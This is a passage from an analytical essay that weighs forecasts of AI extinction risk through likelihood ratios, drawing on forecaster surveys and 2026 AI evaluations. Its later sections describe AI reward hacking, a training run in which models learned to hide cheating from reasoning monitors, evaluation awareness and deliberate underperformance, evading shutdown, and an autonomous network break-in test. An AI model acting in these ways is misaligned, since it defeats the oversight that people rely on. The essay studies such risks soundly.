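Prominent individuals give much higher numbers. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has said 10% to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute nonetheless cites his figure as the chance of extinction.

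Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. This result doesn't show how likely they think extinction is, because a person could hold that view whether they put the chance at 1% or 50%.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

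Some readers of the 2022 results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly encountered the arguments that AI is dangerous. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) lends this some support. Among 111 AI experts, 63% had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. But only about a tenth of the people Field invited took part, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary.

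The 2023 project by Rosenberg and colleagues was a better test. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put AI extinction below 1% in the tournament, and 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put existential catastrophe above 10%. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a recommended series of essays and questioned researchers from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's views. By the end, each group could describe the other's case much as the other group did.

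The two groups' estimates hardly moved. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had begun to react to AI that spring, not to anything a sceptic had said.

The sceptics' final median odds are 1 to 832 and the concerned group's are 1 to 4, so evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 208, or 7.7 bits, to bring a sceptic to the concerned group's position. This ratio is 26 times the one between the tournament's superforecasters and experts. The difference is unsurprising, because Rosenberg and colleagues picked these people for disagreeing.

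The sceptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time, and that some people would survive almost any attempt to kill everyone. They saw no good evidence that AI systems would want to harm people in large numbers, and they expected engineers and governments to respond to early signs of trouble. The concerned group thought survival would require many things to go right. They held that nobody knows how to align a highly capable system, that AI companies have strong incentives to be careless, and that humans would be an obstacle to a system with almost any goal. They considered base rates a poor guide to a technology this new.

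Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. One group thought it was the claim that AI will kill off humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the other thought it was the claim that humans will continue to live safely alongside something smarter than they are.

Both sceptics and concerned participants thought powerful AI was likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The gap between their risk estimates shrinks quickly when the question is about something less final than existential catastrophe, or allows more time.

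| Outcome caused by AI | Sceptics | Concerned | Factor between their odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 208 |
| Death of over 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 47 |
| Extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being, by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 6.5 |
| The same list, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.6 |

The sceptics also expected serious trouble from AI at some point, but they spread the risk over centuries. The median sceptic thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, compared with 2045 for the median concerned participant. The sceptics expected the last few tasks to take a long time to automate, as they have with self-driving cars, and doubted that a machine could gain much power over the physical world before robots improved a great deal.

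A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project was harsher on the concerned group, writing that if a long argument fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records, that is an extremely strong signal that the argument isn't good enough. The strength of that signal depends on whether a good argument would have persuaded them. These sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, whatever the merits of a particular one. Suppose such people would reject 95% of unsound arguments and 70% of sound ones. Their rejection then has a likelihood ratio of 0.74, which lowers the odds that the argument is sound by only about a quarter.

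### Likelihood ratios implied by the conditional forecasts

The same 22 people also looked for events that would change their minds. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions that participants spent up to ten minutes on and four that took about an hour. Nearly all concern events that would happen by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe by 2100 would be if the event occurred. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated what each person's estimate of catastrophe would have to be if the event did not occur.

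The table gives the group medians for five of these events. Each factor is the odds of catastrophe if the event happens, divided by the odds if it does not.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: if it happens / if not | Factor | Concerned: if it happens / if not | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% / 0.1% | 10 | 25% / 22.8% | 1.1 |
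| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger | 1.3% / 0.1% | 13 | 17% / 23.4% | 0.67 |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 1% / 0.02% | 50 | 28% / 16.7% | 1.9 |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.1% / 0.1% | 1 | 2% / 23.8% | 0.065 |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 0.2% / 0.12% | 1.7 | 40% / 18.9% | 2.9 |

Sceptics would change their estimates most in response to demonstrations of danger, while the concerned group would respond most to good news about alignment. A theoretical solution to alignment would cut the concerned group's odds by a factor of about 15 but leave the median sceptic's unchanged. Sceptics who never relied on the theoretical case for danger have no reason to change their estimates when that case is rebutted. They also had little reason to trust the verdict, since the concerned group would choose the experts who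 judged whether the problem was solved.

These factors are easy to misread, because they compare an event with its absence and not with what a person believes today. One concerned participant, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Riley, put catastrophe at 30%. Riley gave a 55% chance that testers would find AI able to replicate itself and avoid shutdown, and put catastrophe at 35% if they did. The missing figure, *x*, has to make the average come out right:

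0.55 × 35% + 0.45 × *x* = 30%

which gives *x* = 23.9%. The odds at 35% are 1.7 times the odds at 23.9%, but the finding itself would multiply Riley's present odds by less than 1.3. The rest of the factor is the relief Riley would feel if 2030 came and testers had found nothing. For the median sceptic the distinction hardly matters. They gave the finding a 1% chance, so its absence would tell them almost nothing and their present estimate is practically the same as their "if not" estimate.

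The medians can also mislead, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Blake, a sceptic, would estimate 0.22% if testers made the finding and 0.196% if they didn't, a factor of 1.1. Flint, another sceptic, has a factor of 1.2. Both are far below the sceptics' group figure of 10. In the concerned group, Riley's factor of 1.7 is well above the group figure of 1.1. That figure is low partly because members would move in opposite directions. Some thought the finding would mean that dangerous AI was closer, while others thought it would show that testers can catch dangerous abilities in time.

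Participants disagreed about direction on other questions too. Ten of the 22 thought that a year of economic growth above 15% by 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign of very powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had kept such AI under control. Several popular topics, including American growth rising to 4% a year and a law requiring companies to test AI before release, had no effect on the estimate of the median member of either group.

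Quick answers were not very stable either. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on the two escalating disasters, their median probability of catastrophe if these happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour, it was 17%, so the same event went from raising their estimate to slightly lowering it. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. Disasters causing $1 billion and then $10 billion of damage would count, and answers depend heavily on whether a person pictures a costly software failure or 100,000 deaths.

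Even allowing for these doubts about precision, the sceptics' answers are very low. None of the 37 events would take the median sceptic above about 1.5%. The strongest demonstrations of danger would multiply the sceptics' odds by 10 to 13, while the two groups' odds differ by a factor of 208. Two findings of that strength, if independent, would nearly close the gap, raising the median sceptic's estimate from 0.12% to about 17%. But most of the events would be signs of the same thing, that AI is more capable and less controllable than the sceptics believe, so a second event would raise the estimate much less than the first. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask forecasters how two findings together would change their estimates.

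The superforecasters' own opinions are an example of the overlap. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters as a group would come to put the risk at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Most participants probably reasoned that if people they trust changed their minds, something must have happened to justify it. That is reasonable, but it means the change of mind reflects other evidence, and a sceptic who has already counted that evidence should not count the change of mind as well.

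### How far people can expect to change their minds

Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1% cannot coherently expect to become much more worried. Their present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one. If that average were higher, they would already have reason to raise their estimate.

If a person now at 0.1% has a chance *q* of later holding 1% or more, those cases alone contribute at least *q* × 1% to the average of their possible later estimates, which must equal 0.1%. The other cases can't contribute less than zero, so *q* can be at most 10%, and even that requires the estimate to fall to zero in all of them. In general, the chance of rising from *p* to *r* or higher is at most *p*/*r*. The median sceptic, at 0.12%, can therefore give at most a 0.6% chance to ever reaching the concerned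 group's 20%.

The limit is much looser in the other direction. A 20% chance of catastrophe implies an 80% chance of no catastrophe, and a 0.12% chance implies 99.88%. Dividing 80% by 99.88% gives about 80%, the highest probability a concerned participant can coherently give to ending up as relaxed as the sceptics. It is therefore coherent for a worried person to think they will probably stop worrying, but not for a sceptic to think they will probably become worried.

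This explains some of the project's disappointing results without assuming that anyone was stubborn. A question can have a large effect on a sceptic only if the sceptic thinks the alarming answer is very unlikely, so the sceptic's expected change of view is small. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by how much each was expected to reduce disagreement, weighting each outcome by its probability. The question about replication and shutdown was one of the best, but it was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. Most of that reduction came from the chance that testers would find nothing by the end of 2030 and the concerned participant would lower their estimate slightly.

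The limit applies only to how much people expect their estimates to change. An event that a sceptic gives one chance in 10,000 could still raise their estimate to 50% overnight if it were far more probable in a world headed for catastrophe.

It also gives a way to check whether someone's stated views fit together. A sceptic who says that a certain finding would take them to 10%, and that the finding has a 30% chance of happening, must already put the risk at 3% or more. The median sceptic passes the check. A 1% chance of the finding about replication and shutdown, times a 1% risk if it happens, uses up only a tenth of their 0.1%. If they accepted the concerned group's 25% chance of that finding and kept their other answers, their estimate would rise to

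0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.1% = 0.33%

which is still far from 20%. The two groups mainly disagree about what such a finding would mean.

People may not update as they say they will. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 forecasts (2% of the total) for contradicting one another. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would change their estimates very little, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because politicians had started to take notice.

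### What the 2025 scores are worth

By 2025 the first of the tournament's short-range questions had answers, and the experts had done better than the superforecasters on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

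| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred. The superforecasters had predicted an Olympiad gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

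Each ratio in the table is a likelihood ratio favouring the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. The four multiply to about 65, or 6 bits, so someone who started at even odds between the two views would end up at about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts'.

The ratio of 65 is too high because it treats the four questions as independent. Language models improved faster than either group expected, and anyone who underestimated that trend was bound to do badly on all four questions. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. No superforecaster would have endorsed the first figure, since anyone who had seen AI do far better than expected on three of the tests would have raised their forecast for the fourth. At the other extreme, the outcomes might be as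 strongly correlated as the forecasts allow. The chance of all four would then equal that of the least likely one, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, and the ratio would be only 3.7. The real ratio is probably somewhere between 3.7 and 65, and I don't think anyone can reliably estimate it to two digits.

Looking only at the AI questions also makes the experts seem more accurate than they were overall. They expected more change than the superforecasters did in green technology too, and were wrong. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Across all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. A habit of expecting rapid change would explain why the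 experts did well on AI but badly on hydrogen.

Some separate evidence suggests that superforecasters are slow to keep up with AI in particular. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a contest from 2021 to 2023 in which superforecasters underestimated progress by more than any other group. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. The contest also used the MATH test, so its evidence partly overlaps with the tournament's.

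A group's better forecasting score is at most a reason to move towards its estimate of extinction risk. The ratio of 65 can't be used to multiply the odds of extinction, because it compares two groups of forecasters, while those odds compare extinction with survival. Multiplying the superforecasters' odds by 65 would turn 0.38% into 20%, far above the estimate of the experts who earned the better score. Someone who gave each group equal weight would start at about 1.7%. A ratio of 3.7 in the experts' favour would raise that to 2.4%, and a ratio of 65 would raise it to just under 3%.

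Even that assumes that people who forecast test scores well also forecast extinction well. The tournament's near-zero correlation between short-range accuracy and long-range estimates does not support this assumption. The correlation was calculated across all the scored questions, including those on energy and weapons, so it doesn't show whether the people who did best on AI alone were more worried. But the main dispute was never about faster progress. The superforecasters who assumed that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070 still put extinction by 2100 at 1%.

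More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. For one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and the experts gave 9%. If he has, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour. If he hasn't, it will be only 1.09 in the superforecasters' favour, because both groups thought it unlikely that he would.

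## What the behaviour of AI systems adds

Most of the questions Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants in 2023 cover the period to 2030, but some already have answers. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and outside testers also published a good deal about what the newest systems can do and how they behave, and people on both sides of the argument cite it.

### Which of the 2023 events have happened

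The participants worked from short written definitions, several of which are narrower than their titles suggest. One definition refers to METR by its old name, ARC Evals. METR tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

| Event by 2030 | What counts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous mathematical problem | AI supplies the key pieces of a solution to the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem | Happened |
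| Testers find that AI could survive on its own | METR or a similar project concludes that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild" | Disputed |
| Power-seeking | A leading model shows "actual capability for sustained deception of human experts" | Disputed |
| AI writes AI | Without being asked, an AI writes AI software that is better at writing AI software, and deploys it without permission | Not happened |
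| Warning shot | AI causes over 10,000 deaths or over $10 billion of damage within three days | Not happened |
| Alignment solution | Most people who have thought carefully about a theoretical solution agree that it should work | Not happened |

The clearest answer is in mathematics. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium Prize list. But the median sceptic had expected to learn nothing about the risk of catastrophe from such an event. The median concerned participant had expected to learn about a twentieth as much from it as from that group's most informative question, which was about explosive economic growth.

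The question about survival is hard to settle because "evade deactivation" is vague. It could mean that when someone switches off one copy of a model, the other copies start a new one, or that a model breaks into guarded computing clusters and runs there, which would take a team of human engineers. The definition also requires testers to show all three abilities in real conditions or a close simulation, and nobody attempted that in the tests described below. The power-seeking question is also hard to settle. People can say that it has happened if they count deception in a staged test, or that it hasn't if they require a model to fool experts for a long time in a situation nobody staged.

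A shorter version of the survival question was titled "Evidence of misalignment", meaning evidence that AI has aims its developers did not intend, but its text was only about what AI can do. A model could have all three abilities and never use them against anyone.

Whether the event "AI writes AI" has happened depends on a few words in its definition. AI systems now do a substantial part of AI research, but they do it because people ask them to, so the event has not happened. One concerned participant had given it a 75% chance by 2030, and one sceptic 10%.

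### Ability, aims and control

The concerned group worries most about a scenario in which AI becomes able to overpower people, acts on aims that conflict with human survival, and escapes every attempt to stop it. An observation can be strong evidence about an AI's abilities without being evidence about its aims.

Suppose there was a 90% chance of seeing AI as capable as today's by 2026 if AI is on course to cause extinction, and a 60% chance if it is not. (These percentages, and similar ones below, are illustrative rather than measured.) The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises an estimate of 0.38% to 0.57% and one of 3% to 4.4%. The 60% is high because a future in which AI cures diseases and harms nobody also needs capable AI. Even the sceptics of 2023 expected machines to surpass people at most mental work this century.

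For a ratio of 10, an observation must be rare if AI is not going to cause extinction, for example 9% likely if it is not and 90% likely if it is. Such an observation would raise a probability of 0.38% to 3.7%, and one of 3% to 24%. The ratio might be that high if a company discovered that a model in ordinary use, with no tester involved, had spent months hiding money and computing power from it. Most observations so far have ratios much closer to 1.5.

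### A break-in at a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a hacking test in Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security. Constantin (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months on the network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, Zero Energy contained no weak path for the models to find.

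OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on all 11 attempts that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its networks before.

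The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards to find out the most they could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes two other limitations: no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

This is a test of ability. It also bears a little on control, since a system that can break into a guarded network may be harder to keep inside one. It has no bearing on aims, because the testers told the models to break in, and a model that did so was obeying. (A person who wants to do harm could supply the aims, so the result matters more for the misuse of AI than for AI that turns on its makers.)

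A worried reader will care most about the speed of progress. In April 2026 a model completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network for the first time, and by November a model had completed a much harder one. A sceptical reader can answer that real companies fight back. One participant in the 2023 project argued that even a superintelligent AI might fail to hack military computers if many other systems, nearly as capable, had an interest in preventing it. The simulated networks had no defenders, so the results can't test that argument. I would give the result about the same ratio as capable AI in general, 1.5.

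Neither the model's perfect score nor the institute's surprise makes the test stronger evidence than that. Twelve successes out of 12 leave little doubt that this model can break into this network, but they are not 12 independent pieces of evidence about extinction, just as repeated measurements through the same bad cable were not independent evidence about neutrinos. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". But if a result had only a 5% chance of happening this soon whether or not AI will cause extinction, its likelihood ratio is 1, however surprising it was.

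### Tasks that take people a day or more

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon, the length of task that a system has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software. For each AI system, they then fit a curve relating task length to the system's chance of success.

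In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

Outside analysts have checked these figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon might really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tenfold increases in task length do not all add the same difficulty. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

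These corrections matter for predicting what AI will do next year, but they hardly affect an estimate of extinction. AI has become far more capable whether the true horizon is 12 hours or 62, and that growth could occur whether or not AI eventually causes extinction.

Models did less well on METR's tests of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that companies improve their models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics.

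Sceptics can take some comfort from models' weakness on open-ended tasks, because overpowering humanity would also be open-ended, with no answer key and no chance to practise. Worried readers will point out that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, and that a weakness in 2026 is a poor guide to 2036. Sayash Kapoor, one of the two computer scientists who rejected every reference class for AI extinction, was not surprised by the weak results and said that a fuller understanding would need much more work.

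### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI makes AI research faster, people may have less time to notice mistakes and correct them. That makes the pace of research relevant to control as well as to ability. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure the effect inside a company, and METR's researchers had unusual access to do it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main finding: capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one.)

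Mowshowitz, a blogger who has long expected AI to be dangerous, concludes that full self-improvement may be less than a year away and would probably kill everyone. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates by naive extrapolation that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

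Google reached a calmer conclusion on the same question in the same month. Its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. Both findings could be right, since they concern different companies. They may also differ because one concerns how fast capabilities are rising and the other whether the whole research process has sped up.

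Suppose a doubling like the one at Anthropic had a 60% chance of appearing by 2026 if AI is on course to cause human extinction, and a 30% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 2, somewhat higher than for ability alone, because people worried about extinction have specifically predicted fast progress for years. But Mowshowitz's prediction that everyone would die depends much more on a prior belief that superintelligence would be lethal, which the assessment did not test. Someone who puts extinction at 1% even if powerful AI arrives, as the median superforecaster did in 2022, can accept every figure METR published and stay near 1%.

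### What a reassuring result is worth

Google's tests of Argon bear more directly on AI systems' aims. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

The clean result on sabotage should lower the estimated probability of extinction, by the same arithmetic that raises it after bad results. Suppose a leading model in 2026 would pass such tests 95% of the time if AI is not on course to cause extinction, and 57% of the time if it is. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6, which lowers a prior of 3% to 1.8% and a prior of 0.38% to 0.23%.

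A worried reader will think 57% is much too low, because some other system would cause a catastrophe in 2060, and good behaviour from a model in 2026 is hardly surprising. A dangerous model might also recognise the test and behave well until it was over. Google's report has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its tests on weapons. If the 57% should be 90%, the ratio is 0.95 and the result lowers 3% only to 2.8%. A sceptic can fairly object that this reasoning treats bad behaviour as evidence of danger but good behaviour as almost no evidence of safety. That asymmetry is legitimate only if the worried reader would have predicted good behaviour with 90% confidence before the test.

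Google found by accident how a reassuring sign can lose its value. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can monitor it for signs of cheating, which means earning a high score by a shortcut without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the safety report's account of a small training run, not used for any product, in which a penalty for cheating was mistakenly applied to the written reasoning. Over the run, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about cheating in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

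These are among the few likelihoods in the debate that anyone has measured. If the reasoning behind honest solutions never mentions cheating, then reasoning that doesn't mention cheating had a likelihood ratio of 0.11 at the start of the run and 0.36 at the end. A monitor who saw such reasoning could divide the odds of a shortcut by about 9 at the start, but by less than 3 at the end.

A concerned reader could say that training against visible bad behaviour can teach a model to hide it, which is one of the ways people have said control would fail. A sceptical reader could say that a company noticed a fault in a small experiment, measured it, published the figures and now cites them as a reason not to penalise what its models write. I find both readings reasonable, which suggests that the likelihood ratio for extinction is near 1. Companies train models to get high scores, so we would expect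 models to game their grading whether or not AI will cause extinction.

### Tests built to provoke failure

The sceptics of 2023 said that demonstrations of danger would shift their views most. But testers have to set up most demonstrations, and the setup affects how much evidence a failure provides.

A harmless model might misbehave in 1% of the strange situations testers invent for it. If they try 200 situations, it has an 87% chance of misbehaving at least once. Even if a dangerous model were certain to misbehave at least once, the likelihood ratio for "testers found a case of misbehaviour" would be only 1.15. The testers can provide much stronger evidence by choosing the situations in advance and reporting how many led to misbehaviour. If the model misbehaved in 40 of the 200, a 1% rate could not plausibly explain the result.

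When a test pushes a model hard towards bad behaviour, a failure is weaker evidence of danger, because more harmless models would fail too. A pass is also stronger evidence of safety, provided the model took the situation to be real. Argon's clean result on sabotage is therefore stronger evidence than it would be if Google had only watched the model work and not tried to tempt it.

Concerned people do not always find failures alarming. One of them would have lowered their estimate from 21% to 18% if sustained deception of experts had occurred. On the survival question, some thought a positive finding would prompt governments to act.

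### Results that companies choose to publish

A reader also has to ask which results would have been published. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it said which kinds of evidence it had left out. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders are therefore updating mainly on METR's judgement, and they can't check whether they would have read the evidence the same way.

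Selective reporting distorts the evidence most when it is undisclosed. Suppose a company runs ten independent tests, and a model on the dangerous path has a 57% chance of passing each, compared with 95% for other models. If the model passes all ten and the company reports them all, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.006. If the company would have published any one pass and withheld the failures, a single published pass has a ratio of almost exactly 1, because even the dangerous model would pass at least one test 99.98% of the time.

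Press coverage favours alarming results. Journalists are more likely to write about a model that "blew through" a test than about GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed the same test on every attempt. The institute published both results, so readers can correct most of this bias by reading the original.

### Several findings with one cause

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the longer time horizons and the break-in at Zero Energy might each warrant a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the faster research at Anthropic a ratio of 2. The product is 6.75, which would raise the superforecasters' estimate from 0.38% to 2.5%, most of the way to the experts' 3%.

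But the findings are almost certainly not independent. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures of AI ability sped up at about the time companies released the first reasoning models in 2024. It suggests that programming and mathematics suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers, and adds that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up as much. Proving theorems, writing software, breaking into a network and running AI experiments all give some feedback on whether an attempt has succeeded, so one advance in training could explain all four results.

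Suppose such an advance had a 90% chance of arriving by now if AI is on course to cause extinction, and a 45% chance if it is not. The advance then has a likelihood ratio of 2. If it is the only connection between the four findings and extinction, their combined ratio cannot exceed 2 either, and adding 40 more findings like them would not raise that limit. The estimate therefore rises from 0.38% to 0.76% at most.

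Argon's clean result on sabotage is evidence about its aims, so it is more nearly independent of the other evidence. A sceptic who starts from 0.38% and gives this result a likelihood ratio of 0.6 gets a combined ratio of 1.2 and a final probability of 0.46%. Someone who starts from the same figure but thinks a dangerous model would probably have passed too uses 0.95 and ends at 0.72%.
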